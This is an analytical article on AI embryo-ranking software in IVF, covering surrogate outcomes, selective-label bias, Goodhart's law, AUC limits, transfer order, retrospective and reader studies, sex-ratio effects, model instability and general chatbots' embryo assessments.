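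If an earlier trial measured both fetal heartbeats and live births, researchers can estimate the risk that embryo selection increases heartbeats but reduces births in a new trial that measured only heartbeats. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) calculate such a probability in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*. Their result depends on how much they assume the new study could differ from the old one, which is hard to judge when a company has retrained its model between the trials.

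A favourable average can also hide harm to some patients. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work by Ma and colleagues that bounds the share of people who have a good surrogate result but a worse true outcome.

### Learning only from the embryos that clinics chose

Clinics observe birth outcomes only for the embryos they transfer, a problem called selective labels. Their records can therefore be used to estimate only P(birth given image, transferred), while a ranking needs P(birth given image) for every embryo in the cohort. The two probabilities are equal if embryologists chose embryos at random or using only what the image shows. They can differ if embryologists also used a chromosome result or a detail visible only at another focal depth.

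Suppose 100 embryos look alike in the stored images, but fifty have a 40% chance of birth because of an advantage the images don't capture, and the other fifty have a 10% chance. If the embryologist notices the advantage and transfers only the first fifty, the recorded birth rate for embryos that look like this will be 40%, although the average for all 100 is 25%. Software trained on these records will overrate such embryos when it scores them without the embryologist's help.

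The records also need to include transfers of many types of embryo. If embryologists never transfer a certain type, the data contain no outcomes for it, and the model's score for that type is extrapolated from other embryos. More records from the same clinics would not help unless the embryologists started transferring that type.

Comparisons between sibling embryos are especially hard to learn from. Kragh and Karstoft point out that PGT-A gives results for several siblings at once, while pregnancy results arrive one by one, in ranked order, until a transfer succeeds. Suppose an embryologist correctly ranks a patient's two embryos, whose chances of birth are 0.5 and 0.3. The patient has the second transferred only if the first fails, so if her records contain one success and one failure, the success belongs to the lower-ranked embryo. A model trained on such pairs without correction would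 learn to reverse a correct ranking. Patients who return for a second child are an exception, because they may have a sibling embryo transferred after a success.

Some developers, including those of IVY and iDAScore, filled the gaps by labelling discarded embryos as failures. If the decision to discard depends only on the image, a model trained this way learns:

P(positive label given image) = P(transferred given image) × P(heartbeat given image)

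For each type of embryo, the model learns a score equal to the share of labelled embryos that clinics transferred, multiplied by the chance that a transferred embryo produces a heartbeat. Suppose type C embryos have a 0.40 chance of a heartbeat if transferred, but embryologists dislike their appearance and discard half of them. The model learns a score of 0.20. Type D embryos have a lower chance, 0.30, but embryologists transfer 90% of them, so the model learns a score of 0.27. The model ranks D above C because embryologists transferred D more often, even though transferred C embryos are more likely to produce a heartbeat.

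Giving discarded embryos less weight in training reduces the distortion. If each discarded embryo counts a quarter as much as a transferred one, the scores become 0.32 for C and 0.29 for D, and the order is right again. Version 2 of iDAScore moved in this direction. Calibrating the scores afterwards cannot correct a wrong order if the calibration only stretches or compresses the scale.

How much this matters depends on how many discarded embryos could have become babies. An embryo with an abnormal chromosome result can still lead to a live birth. *Why the hypothesis of embryo selection in IVF/ICSI must finally be reconsidered* (Gleicher, Gayete-Lafuente and colleagues, 2025) cites live births from embryos that PGT-A had classed as aneuploid or as a mixture of normal and abnormal cells. The biopsy takes cells from the embryo's outer layer, which may not match the cells that form the fetus.

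Adding discarded embryos to iDAScore's training data barely changed its AUC among transferred embryos. This is some reassurance about the embryos that embryologists already favour, but little about those they narrowly reject, because those embryos have no outcomes to check the scores against.

Once clinics follow the software, its scores determine which outcomes they see next. If the model scores a type of embryo too low, clinics will rarely transfer it, and the next training set will contain little evidence to correct the mistake.

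### Goodhart's law when the embryo cannot react

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four versions, which they call adversarial, causal, extremal and regressional.

The adversarial version of Goodhart's law requires someone who learns how a measure works and manipulates it, as a school might teach to a test, and an embryo cannot do this. Companies and clinics can choose flattering statistics to publish, but that does not change which of a patient's embryos the software ranks first.

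In the causal version of this failure, someone raises embryos' scores in a way that does not affect their chance of live birth. This does not happen when a clinic only ranks sibling embryos, because ranking does not change them. It could happen if a laboratory switched to a new culture medium because embryos grown in it scored higher. The medium might make embryos expand sooner without making them more likely to result in a live birth.

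In the extremal version, a pattern learned from ordinary cases no longer holds in unusual ones. A search through millions of possible designs will often find one that scores well for the wrong reason. The software has little room for such a search when a patient has five blastocysts, and it cannot create new embryos. The risk is greater if a clinic lets the software score whole cohorts, including types of embryo with few real outcomes in the training data.

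The regressional version applies to every imperfect score. A high score partly reflects a good embryo and partly reflects error in the embryo's favour, so the embryo with the top score tends to be less good than it looks. If both the true chances and the errors follow bell curves, the expected true chance of an embryo with score s is:

m + r × (s − m), where r = variance of true chances ÷ (variance of true chances + variance of errors)

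Here m is the average chance. Suppose the birth chances of five sibling embryos average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the errors in their scores have the same standard deviation. Then r is 0.5. The top score will be about 0.56 on average, but the embryo with that score will have a true chance of about 0.48. Choosing with a perfect ranking would give a chance of about 0.52, and choosing at random would give 0.40.

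In this example, selecting on the noisy score still achieves about 70% of the possible gain. Because of regressional error, the chosen embryo tends to do worse than its score predicts, but this error does not by itself make selection worse than chance. That requires the score to be systematically wrong, for instance because it rewards something that makes pregnancies less likely to last.

### The limit set by chance and the mother

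Suppose a clinic knew every embryo's exact chance of birth. It still could not tell which transfers would succeed, since an embryo with a 60% chance fails four times in ten. This puts a ceiling on the AUC of any embryo score:

highest possible AUC = 0.5 + D ÷ [4 × m × (1 − m)]

D is the average difference in birth chance between two randomly chosen embryos, and m is again the average chance. If half of all embryos have a 0.6 chance and the other half a 0.2 chance, D is 0.2 and m is 0.4, so the best possible AUC is 0.71 and the best possible accuracy is 70%. If chances were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best possible AUC would still be only 0.83.

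The iDAScore model's AUC of 0.687 among transferred embryos could mean that the model is mediocre or that it is close to the best any model could do. The best possible AUC depends on how widely embryos' true chances of success vary. Nobody knows this, because a clinic can transfer each embryo only once and sees a single success or failure.

The highest possible AUC is lower when the embryos have similar chances of success. If a group's chances are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, even a perfect score has an AUC of only 0.57. Groups like this may be common after chromosome testing, which removes many of the weakest embryos before the software ranks the rest.

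A carefully chosen embryo with normal chromosomes can still fail to produce a birth. In *Every second counts*, 1,356 of 2,267 transfers of a single euploid embryo (59.8%) led to a birth. Some of the other 40% failed because the embryo had a defect that chromosome testing cannot detect, and others failed for reasons unrelated to the embryo.

The same paper gives a possible example of a cause outside the embryo. It divided the transfers into four groups by how long the doctor took to place the embryo. The slowest quarter had lower odds of birth than the fastest, with an odds ratio of 0.76 after adjustment for the embryo's grade, the doctor, the embryologist and other factors. For an embryo with a 60% chance of birth, that would mean about 53%. The evidence is weak because the confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.99 and a slow transfer may be a sign of difficult anatomy rather than the cause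 of failure. In either case, an image of the embryo would not show the problem.

Some causes affect all of a patient's transfers rather than just one. *Impact of Female Obesity on Cumulative Live Birth Rates* reports that, among patients with damaged or blocked fallopian tubes, 75.7% of women of normal weight had a baby from their first complete cycle, compared with 65.1% of obese women. Weight may affect the eggs as well as the womb, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the embryos. A patient's weight, like her age, doesn't help in choosing between sibling embryos, but it adds to the unexplained variation when a developer pools records from thousands of patients.

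Noise also slows training. Failures from outside causes make the differences between embryos harder to learn, even if they are unrelated to how an embryo looks and so don't bias the model towards one type. Suppose one visible type succeeds 30% of the time and another 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,370 transferred embryos of each type, while Silver and colleagues had 272 real outcomes in total.

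### The order of transfers and the set of embryos

Consider a patient with two frozen blastocysts whose chances of birth are 0.5 and 0.3. She transfers them one at a time until she has a baby or runs out. She ends up without one only if both fail, so her chance of a baby is:

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.65

The order doesn't change the product, but it does change the average number of transfers she needs, which is one plus the chance that the first will fail. That average is 1.5 if the better embryo goes first and 1.7 if it goes second.

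The Dutch embryologist Sebastiaan Mastenbroek and the American fertility doctor Norbert Gleicher have both used this reasoning to argue that better selection cannot raise cumulative live birth rates. Mastenbroek's argument depends on improvements in freezing. When freezing often damaged embryos, it made sense to transfer the best one fresh and risk only the others. Now that nearly all embryos survive freezing, a patient can have all of hers transferred one at a time, and choosing a better order can only shorten the wait for a birth. Selection can reduce births if a clinic throws away embryos that would have succeeded.

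Gleicher and colleagues hold that a cohort's total chance is essentially fixed once the eggs are out of the ovary, apart from differences in laboratory quality. They accept that basic grading is useful, but expect further selection to save a few months at most, and only for patients with many eggs and embryos. Selection also requires more embryos than the patient would transfer anyway, as *Time associations between U.S. birth rates and add-Ons to IVF practice* points out, so a woman with a single blastocyst gains nothing from a ranking.

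| What the clinic does | Chance of a baby if nobody stops early | Average transfers if nobody stops early | Chance of a baby if 30% stop after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers the 0.5 embryo first | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.605 |
| Transfers the 0.3 embryo first | 0.65 | 1.7 | 0.545 |
| Discards the 0.3 embryo | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Discarding the weaker embryo loses far more births than ranking it incorrectly. *Towards a better understanding of preimplantation genetic screening for aneuploidy* simulates 1,000 women under 40 and compares excluding embryos that have an abnormal chromosome result with keeping them and ranking them last.

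Gleicher and colleagues apply the same logic to the now standard practice of growing embryos to day five. An embryo that stops developing in the incubator on day four might have survived in the womb if the clinic had transferred it on day three, so they conclude that longer culture can only lower a cohort's total chance of a live birth. *Blastocyst transfer for all* found no such loss. The cumulative live birth rate per egg collection was 25.5% with a policy of blastocyst transfer and 23.7% with earlier transfer. The raw difference was not significant, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of a live birth were 34% higher with blastocyst transfer. The comparison was retrospective, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

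The main reply to Mastenbroek and Gleicher is that many patients do not use all their embryos. If a share d of patients stop after a first failure, putting the better of two embryos first raises the chance of a baby by:

d × (chance of the better embryo − chance of the weaker embryo)

Suppose two embryos have chances of live birth of 0.5 and 0.3, and d, the chance that a patient stops after a failed first transfer, is 30%. Transferring the better embryo first raises the overall chance of a live birth from 0.545 to 0.605, a gain of 6 percentage points. An embryo lost in the freezer has the same effect in this formula as a patient who stops, so the order mattered more when freezing was unreliable.

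Drop-out is common, but estimates vary with what researchers count. *Another round, another chance* cites discontinuation rates of 37 to 50%, with nearly one in four patients giving up after a first failed attempt. Those figures include patients who had no embryos left and would have needed another egg retrieval. Transferring their embryos in a different order would have changed nothing. In the obesity paper, which has data on the relevant group, 1,175 of the 9,772 patients who had at least one transfer (12%) had no baby and stopped with embryos still frozen. The drop-out rate at the second transfer was about 9.5%. In the two-embryo example, a rate of 10% would reduce the gain from 6 points to 2.

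Money is only part of why patients stop, since early drop-out is also common in countries where the health system pays for treatment. *Stratified Psychosocial Care in Assisted Reproductive Technologies* cites a review of 22 studies, with more than 21,000 patients, that found psychological strain to be among the most frequent reasons. *"Reverse" Dual Stimulation Has Comparable Efficacy, but Higher Efficiency* reports that patients who produce few eggs often lose faith when pregnancy takes a long time, and that an earlier miscarriage makes stopping more likely. A ranking that shortens the wait or prevents miscarriages could therefore lower d as well. But a ranking could also raise d. Gleicher and colleagues mention the disappointment of a patient whose "best" embryo has failed and who has only second-best ones left.

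Miscarriage is a harm in itself, and the order in which embryos are transferred can affect how often it happens, even if no patient drops out. Take embryos A and B from the start of this section. The chance of a loss after the heartbeat scan is 0.15 per transfer for A and 0.055 for B. A patient who transfers one, and then the other if the first fails, has a 0.72 chance of a baby in either order. Transferring A first, the order a heartbeat model would give, leads to about 18 such losses per 100 patients, compared with about 13 if B goes first. The average number of transfers per patient is nearly the same, at 1.55 and 1.51. In this example, the harm from training on heartbeat is almost entirely the extra miscarriages, which a trial that ends at the heartbeat scan would not record.

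Dirican accepts the argument about cumulative births but lists the outcomes that a better ranking could still improve: time to pregnancy, miscarriages per transfer and transfers per birth. Fewer transfers also mean fewer clinic visits. In the two-embryo example, the better order saves 20 transfers per 100 patients, which lowers their total bill only if the software costs them less than those 20 transfers would.

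All of these benefits shrink if sibling embryos have similar chances, as Gleicher and colleagues argue. They cite young egg donors, some of whom consistently produce more babies per egg than others, as evidence that embryos differ more between patients than within a cohort. This evidence does not show that siblings are nearly identical, and about half of the tested blastocysts in the series of 581 couples were not euploid. But a chromosome test or a basic grade may already have revealed the largest differences before the software ranks the remaining embryos.

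Even a real gain in cumulative births would be hard to detect. Suppose each patient has two embryos, with a 0.5 and a 0.3 chance of live birth, and 10% of patients drop out after a failed first transfer. Then 63.5% of patients have a baby if the better embryo is always transferred first, compared with 61.5% if it is always transferred second. A trial would need about 9,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Embryologists already put the better embryo first much of the time, so using software instead could raise the birth rate by less than 2 percentage points.

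## Tests on stored embryo records

Most of the evidence on embryo-ranking software comes from retrospective studies. Researchers run the software on images or videos that a clinic stored years earlier, then compare its scores with what happened after the transfers. They can cover thousands of embryos in a few weeks because they don't have to wait for new pregnancies, as they would in a trial. But embryologists had already decided which embryos to transfer, and their decisions distort many of the accuracy figures, usually in the software's favour.

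### Headline accuracy and useful accuracy

IVY's developers reported an AUC of 0.93 for predicting a fetal heartbeat, and Afnan and colleagues note that a value above 0.9 is usually considered outstanding. But clinics had discarded about 80% of the embryos used to calculate IVY's AUC. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* cites a later analysis that corrected for this and found that IVY's accuracy was 55%, only slightly better than guessing. The same paper gives an AUC of 0.98 for STORK at reproducing embryologists' grades. When STORK's developers tested it on pregnancy outcomes, its accuracy was 51.85%.

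An outside test of iDAScore version 1 gives a more realistic estimate of its accuracy. *Towards Automation in IVF* tested the software on 3,604 blastocysts from 1,232 treatment cycles at a clinic in Rome. The clinic had supplied none of the training data, although Vitrolife employees helped write the paper. Every blastocyst had a chromosome result, and the clinic had transferred 808 of the euploid ones (those with normal chromosomes). The software's AUC for live birth was 0.66. Transferring only euploid embryos probably lowered the highest AUC that any method could reach for this outcome. For euploidy, the AUC was 0.60 for the software and 0.66 for the embryologists' own assessment. The paper describes the two methods' overall performance as comparable.

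Much of the gap between 0.93 and 0.66 comes from the choice of failures to include. AUC is an average over all pairs of one success and one failure, so a large number of easy failures raises it. Suppose a clinic's records contain 10 successes, 20 transferred embryos that failed and 70 discarded embryos. The software ranks a success above a transferred failure 65% of the time, and above a discarded embryo 99% of the time. Its AUC over all the records is:

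(20 × 0.65 + 70 × 0.99) ÷ 90 = 0.91

If the clinic had kept records of 200 discarded embryos instead of 70, the same software would have an AUC of 0.96. For an embryologist choosing between two usable blastocysts, the relevant AUC would still be only 0.65. The same effect appears in the iDAScore developers' results. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* reports that their model's AUC for ranking transferred embryos is 0.67, far below its AUC among all embryos.

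Adding the patient's age can also greatly inflate an AUC. In a hypothetical data set, half of the transfers are to younger women and succeed 50% of the time, and half are to older women and succeed 10% of the time. A program that uses only the woman's age, and scores younger women's embryos higher, gives every embryo in a cohort the same score, so it can't help choose among them. But 83% of the successes and 36% of the failures come from younger women, so the program's AUC is 0.74 with ties counted as half, which is higher than iDAScore's in Rome.

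*Clinical evaluation and predictive model development of AI-based non-invasive embryo selection* (Zhu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed model built from 300 cycles at a hospital in Taiyuan, China. The model's candidate inputs included the woman's age, weight and hormone levels as well as embryo scores. They report an AUC of 0.89, and they set aside 30% of the data, about 90 cycles, for testing. The result may be useful for advising patients, but it cannot show how well the embryo scores rank sibling embryos.

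In *Decoupling implantation prediction and embryo ranking*, Erlich, Saravelos and colleagues found that adding patients' clinical details to a model improved its predictions of implantation but worsened its ranking of embryos within a cohort. One possible reason is that training then rewards the model largely for telling patients apart. Erlich and colleagues point out that clinicians keep the two tasks separate, ranking a patient's embryos by appearance and using clinical details to decide how many to transfer.

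AUCs from different clinics are not comparable even when the model leaves out age, because the mix of patients still affects them. Ueno, Berntsen and colleagues (2022), in *Correlation between an annotation-free embryo scoring system based on deep learning*, tested iDAScore version 1 on 3,010 transfers at a clinic in Tokyo. The model's AUC for live birth was 0.700 overall, but 0.654 among women aged 38 to 40 and 0.771 among those aged 43 or more. Maresca and colleagues warn that comparing AUCs between studies can mislead for similar reasons.

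### Ranking siblings in the Rome records

The Rome clinic had chromosome results for whole cohorts of sibling embryos, so *Towards Automation in IVF* could test how the software ranked embryos within each cohort. In 587 cycles, the patient had at least one euploid and one aneuploid blastocyst. The software ranked a euploid blastocyst first in 63% of these cycles. The embryologists, judging by appearance, ranked a euploid blastocyst first in 47% and an aneuploid one first in 24%. If the remaining 29% were ties and had been broken at random, the embryologists would have ranked a euploid blastocyst first in about 62% of cycles, almost the same as the software.

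The software's scores also added little information about chromosomes beyond the embryologists' quality grouping. The scores separated euploid from aneuploid blastocysts of the same age, but not within the same quality group. This suggests that the software relied on much the same visual signs as the embryologists.

Birth outcomes were harder to use. The software disagreed with the embryologists' ranking in 48% of the 202 cycles that had at least two euploid blastocysts and a live birth. But in 29% of the 202 cycles, the software's first choice was an embryo with no known outcome, so the records might show which choice was better in only about a fifth.

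### Why stored records favour new software

Published comparisons often report that software does much better than embryologists. *Embryo selection through artificial intelligence versus embryologists*, a 2023 systematic review, concluded that AI "consistently outperformed the clinical teams" in all the studies it covered. Scientific American cited a 2023 review in which AI models predicted successful pregnancies with 81.5% accuracy and embryologists with 51%, which at face value is little better than chance.

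Kragh and Karstoft used a simulation to show how a misleading lead can arise. Kragh worked for Vitrolife, which sells embryo-scoring software, so this was an argument against the kind of evidence that helps sell such products. The simulation has four steps:

1. It creates 1,000 imaginary embryos, of which 400 would succeed if transferred and 600 would fail.
2. Each embryo gets two scores between 0 and 1. One represents the embryologists' judgment and the other a new AI model. Both methods give successes an average of about 0.65 and failures about 0.35, with the same spread, so they are equally good. Each has an AUC of 0.76 over all 1,000 embryos.
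3. The clinic transfers only the embryos that the embryologists scored above 0.5.
4. A researcher later compares the two methods on the transferred embryos, since only these have known outcomes.

The embryologists' AUC falls to 0.59 on the transferred embryos because they had already screened out the failures they could recognize, leaving the ones they misjudged. The AI model took no part in the selection, so it can still give low scores to many of the remaining failures. The size of its false lead depends on how closely its scores match the embryologists'.

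| Correlation between the two sets of scores | Embryologists' AUC on transferred embryos | AI model's AUC on transferred embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 1 (identical) | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The same bias distorts accuracy. With a correlation of 0.25, the AI model and the embryologists are each right for 70% of the full set of embryos, but among the transferred embryos the model is right for 71% and the embryologists for 60%. The more strictly the embryologists select, the more the comparison overstates the AI model's advantage. The bias always works against the method that chose the embryos, so if a clinic started to follow the model's ranking, its later records would make the model look worse than it is.

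Real clinics do not use a single cutoff, but Kragh and Karstoft argue that the bias remains whenever the human method in the comparison resembles the one used to choose embryos for transfer. Eight of the 13 studies they surveyed compared software with embryologists on stored records without mentioning the bias. One of the eight was the first iDAScore paper, which Kragh had co-written. Three of the eight claimed a statistically significant advantage for the software.

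Some comparisons also judged embryologists on a task they do not normally do. Kragh and Karstoft point out that ERICA's developers tested embryologists on predicting chromosome results, which they are not trained to do. Life Whisperer's developers needed a yes-or-no prediction for each embryo, which embryologists had never given, so they counted every grade of 3BB or higher as a prediction of success. *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* argues that this cutoff oversimplifies how embryologists decide.

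Selecting patients by their number of transfers can bias a comparison even further. *Artificial intelligence-powered assisted ranking of sibling embryos* (2024) examined EMBRYOLY, a tool that ranks embryos from time-lapse video, using records of 2,666 egg retrievals in France, Spain and Morocco. It estimated that the software's ranking could have raised the first-cycle pregnancy rate from 19.8% to 44.1%. This estimate covered only patients with several transfers, and most patients have a second transfer because the first one failed.

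If 100 patients each have two blastocysts, with chances of success of 0.5 and 0.3, and the embryologist correctly transfers the better one first, 50 patients succeed at once. Unless they return for another child, these patients never enter the comparison. Among the other 50, the second transfer succeeds for 15 and fails for 35. A researcher who looks only at these 50 finds that the embryologist's first choice never worked. Reordering each pair by coin toss would put a successful embryo first for 7 or 8 of them, so choosing at random would appear to raise the success rate from 0% to about 15%.

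### Reader studies

A reader study gives embryologists and software the same images and the same question. The largest recent one is *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection*, which tested EMBRYOAID, a model from the Polish company MIM Fertility. The researchers sorted 3,362 day-five embryos that clinics had transferred one at a time into 1,681 pairs, each with one success and one failure from the same clinic. Success meant a positive hormone test in 1,237 pairs and a live birth in the other 444. Twenty embryologists with 2 to 37 years of experience saw one still picture of each embryo and chose the embryo in each pair that they thought had succeeded.

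| Who chose | Correct choices, all 1,681 pairs |
|---|---|
| Individual embryologists | 64.2% to 68.9% |
| Average embryologist | 67.6% |
| Majority vote of the 20 embryologists | 69.5% |
| EMBRYOAID | 70.1% |

The software did significantly better than 14 of the 20 embryologists, but not significantly better than their majority vote. When it disagreed with an embryologist, it was right about 57% of the time on average. In the 444 live-birth pairs, the software was right 67.6% of the time, while individual embryologists ranged from 60.4% to 67.4%. The embryologists' experience made no clear difference to their accuracy.

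This design avoids several of the problems above, since nobody had to convert a grade into a prediction and no discarded embryos inflated the result. But an embryologist had already selected all the embryos. In Kragh and Karstoft's simulation, such selection alone gave the AI model a lead of 2 AUC points, even when its scores correlated at 0.95 with the embryologists'. EMBRYOAID led the average embryologist by 2.5 points, so selection bias could account for all of its lead.

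The task also differed from clinical work because the embryos in a pair came from the same clinic but not necessarily the same patient, so some successes and failures will have reflected differences between the women. In a clinic, an embryologist can also look at an embryo at several focal depths or watch its development on video. The study shows that the software can read a single picture about as well as a good embryologist, but not whether patients would have more babies if clinics used it.

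*Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking* tested whether software changes what embryologists choose. In each of 90 questions, embryologists ranked four day-five embryos by their chance of pregnancy. Their first choice was correct 38% of the time without the AI scores and 50% of the time with them. The software alone was correct 66% of the time.

The questions may have favored the software, however. Its AUC on a larger set of images from the same seven Korean clinics was 0.716. If each question included one successful embryo and the scores followed bell curves, a model with that AUC would be expected to pick it about half the time. The images also came from transferred embryos, which again puts the human readers at a disadvantage.

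Software can improve a clinic's choices only where its ratings differ from the embryologists'. Nicholson (2026), in *AI in Embryology*, reports an Israeli comparison of iDAScore with Gardner grades for more than 10,500 blastocysts. Both methods rated 70.7% of the embryos highly. Embryos with a good grade but a low AI score had a pregnancy rate of 42.8%, close to the clinic's overall rate of 46%. On this evidence, a low score is a poor reason to reject an embryo that looks good, though such embryos were uncommon and the clinic's overall rate is only a rough comparison.

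### From heartbeat scores to births

Two large studies tested whether iDAScore version 1, which was trained on heartbeat outcomes, also predicts births and miscarriages. One is the Tokyo study by Ueno and colleagues. The other, *Predictive Ability of an Objective and Time-Saving Blastocyst Scoring Model* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), covered 6,291 single frozen transfers at a hospital in Wuhan. Neither clinic had used the software to choose the embryos. Both studies divided the transfers into four groups by score.

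| Outcome | Tokyo, lowest scores | Tokyo, highest scores | Wuhan, lowest scores | Wuhan, highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live births per transfer | 9.3% | 43.1% | 33.2% | 59.8% |
| Miscarriages per clinical pregnancy | 41.0% | 26.0% | 23.1% | 13.7% |
| Boys among single babies | 43.7% | 52.2% | 48.2% | 61.2% |

The Tokyo patients averaged 39.3 years old, compared with 31.5 in Wuhan, which helps explain their lower birth rates. The Tokyo clinic also counted miscarriages from the first sight of a pregnancy sac, while the Wuhan clinic counted them from a heartbeat.

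Some of the difference between score groups comes from the patients' ages, as women with high-scoring embryos were slightly younger in both places. In Tokyo, each extra point multiplied the odds of a live birth by 1.54 after adjustment for age and other factors. The paper's abstract gives the adjusted figure as 1.81, but the results table lists 1.81 as unadjusted. In Wuhan, the adjusted figure was 1.20. The score therefore provides some information about the chance of a live birth beyond the woman's age.

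These records also help test whether ranking by heartbeat could favour pregnancies that do not last. In Wuhan, about 85% of pregnancies with a heartbeat led to a birth in the highest-scoring group, compared with about 75% in the lowest. High-scoring embryos were thus more likely both to produce a heartbeat and to survive after it, unlike embryo A in the earlier example. The Tokyo results show a similar pattern but are less certain. Losses before a heartbeat rose significantly as scores fell, from 13.7% to 24.6% of clinical pregnancies. Losses after a heartbeat also rose, from 14.2% to 21.7% of the remaining pregnancies, but this trend could be due to chance.

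Both studies compare embryos from different patients, so neither shows that the higher-scoring of two sibling embryos is less likely to miscarry. In 2,076 of the 3,010 Tokyo transfers, only one frozen blastocyst was available, so there was no choice between siblings to make.

### Newborn health and the share of boys

Neither study linked an embryo's score to the baby's health at birth. In Wuhan, birth weight, prematurity, pregnancy complications and birth defects did not differ significantly between the score groups. Among 752 single babies in Tokyo, the rate of malformations ranged from 4.0% in the highest-scoring group to 5.6% in the lowest, without a significant trend. These results are reassuring about large effects, but the lowest-scoring Tokyo group had only 71 babies, four of them with malformations, which is too few to rule out smaller differences. The data also don't cover the children's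 health after birth.

The only clear difference was in the babies' sex. In Wuhan, the share of boys rose from 48.2% in the lowest-scoring group to 61.2% in the highest. The increase in Tokyo, from 43.7% to 52.2%, was not statistically significant, but the lowest-scoring group there had so few babies that the data are compatible with either no difference or one as large as Wuhan's.

Embryologists' grades also tend to favor male embryos. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which 72% of the blastocysts with the best grades were male, compared with 40% of those at a lower stage of expansion. In another, 62.5% of transferred blastocysts with excellent morphology were male, compared with 50.8% of those with poor morphology. The Wuhan clinic had chosen embryos by Gardner grade, and 54.3% of the babies there were boys.

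A likely explanation is that male embryos develop slightly faster. Female embryos switch off one of their two X chromosomes, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the energy this takes may slow cell division. Both the Gardner grade and iDAScore give higher scores to embryos that expand early. A scoring network could also detect sex more directly. Scimex's *Can AI predict an embryo's sex before we can?* reports that a model trained on more than 500 embryo videos could predict sex after three days of development.

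The tendency to score male embryos higher varies between tools. *Embryo selection tools in IVF can favour XY embryos* compared the scores of male (XY) and female (XX) embryos under three methods. Male embryos tended to score higher under manual grading by embryologists and under KIDScore D3, an older algorithm based on the timing of development. They did not score significantly higher under CHLOE EQ, a deep learning system, so the difference seen in manual grading does not necessarily appear in software scores.

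*Is there a relationship between morphokinetic parameters* found that IVF embryos that became boys and those that became girls had similar KIDScores and similar timings of cell division. But the clinic had used these scores to help choose which embryos to transfer, and the study looked only at embryos that became babies. Such selection narrows the range of scores and can hide a difference that exists in the full cohort.

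A sex bias in the ranking produces a smaller bias in births. Suppose each patient has one male and one female blastocyst, each with a 0.5 chance of birth, and a method ranks the male first 60% of the time. If every patient continues until she has a baby or runs out of embryos, about 53% of the babies will be boys, because patients whose first transfer fails go on to use the other embryo.

The Persistent's *IVF might be making more boys* quotes the researchers' warning that a systematic preference could alter the sex ratio at birth in populations that use IVF heavily. IVF accounts for up to 8.5% of babies in some countries. If 54.3% of those babies were boys, as in Wuhan, instead of the usual figure of about 51%, the share of boys among all births would rise by about 0.3 percentage points. Replacing embryologists with software would change the ratio only if the software selected male embryos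 more or less often than they do, and the stored records do not measure that.

### Whether retrained models agree

Two models can have the same AUC and still rank a patient's embryos differently. A 2026 study in *Fertility and Sterility* measured how often this happens when researchers train the same kind of model repeatedly on the same data. The journal's podcast, ASRM's *Fertility and Sterility On Air* (2026), describes the design. The team, mostly from Massachusetts General Hospital, trained 50 versions of a model that scores single images. The versions differed only in their seed, the number that sets the random starting point of training. Each version then ranked the embryos of 92 patients from Massachusetts General and 49 from Cornell. The study included only patients with about four or more embryos, enough to make a ranking meaningful.

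The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It was about 0.3. This can be converted into the average correlation between the rankings of any two versions:

(50 × 0.3 − 1) ÷ 49 = 0.29

Two versions of the same model had similar accuracy, but their rankings agreed only weakly on which embryo to transfer first. The researchers also found that the two versions' scores depended on different regions and features of the images.

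Low agreement does little harm if a patient's embryos are equally good, so the study also counted serious errors, in which a model ranked an embryo at expansion stage 1 or 2 first although one at stage 3 or higher was available. This happened in about 15 to 17% of cases, and some of the embryos ranked first had stopped developing before becoming blastocysts. An embryologist would notice most such mistakes, but software that needs this much checking cannot choose embryos by itself.

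On the podcast, the journal's editor, Kurt Barnhart, compared embryo-selection software to a "very, very expensive placebo". He argued that picking the wrong embryo first probably does little harm when a patient has several good ones, because the clinic can transfer the others later. Gleicher and Mastenbroek make the same argument about cumulative births. Its weakness is that some patients stop treatment after a failed transfer.

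A clinic usually works with one fixed version of a commercial model, which gives the same images the same scores every time, so the instability found in these 50 models does not carry over directly. Still, training from another seed could have produced a different version, and a software update could change the ranking of embryos already in the freezer. Developers can reduce this instability by combining several networks, as EMBRYOAID does, because some of their individual errors cancel out. They could also publish the agreement between retrained versions alongside the AUC. Tests across clinics, such as those in *Application of a methodological framework for the development and multicenter validation* (2025), measure whether a model remains accurate on new data, which is a separate problem.

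### General chatbots

Patients can now upload a picture of an embryo to a general chatbot and ask it to assess the embryo. Researchers from the Indian clinic group Oasis Fertility tested how accurate such assessments are in a study presented at ESHRE's 2026 congress. Nicholson reports that they used free-access platforms and gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok blastocyst images from 151 single-embryo transfers, without clinical information, and asked them to predict live birth.

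The four chatbots had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Gemini's predictions matched the outcome most often, in 64.9% of cases, and Grok's least often, in 39.1%. The chatbots' assessments agreed poorly with embryologists' Gardner grades. Most of their errors were predictions of failure for embryos that became babies, which is especially dangerous if a patient gives up on an embryo because of the answer.

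With 151 transfers, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.09. The weakest chatbot may therefore have done no better than chance, and the strongest was not clearly better or worse than specialist software, which reached AUCs of 0.66 for live birth in Rome and 0.70 in Tokyo. Those tests involved different patients, so a fair comparison would need all the systems to score the same embryos. The chatbots' overly pessimistic predictions are a bigger problem for giving advice than for ranking embryos.

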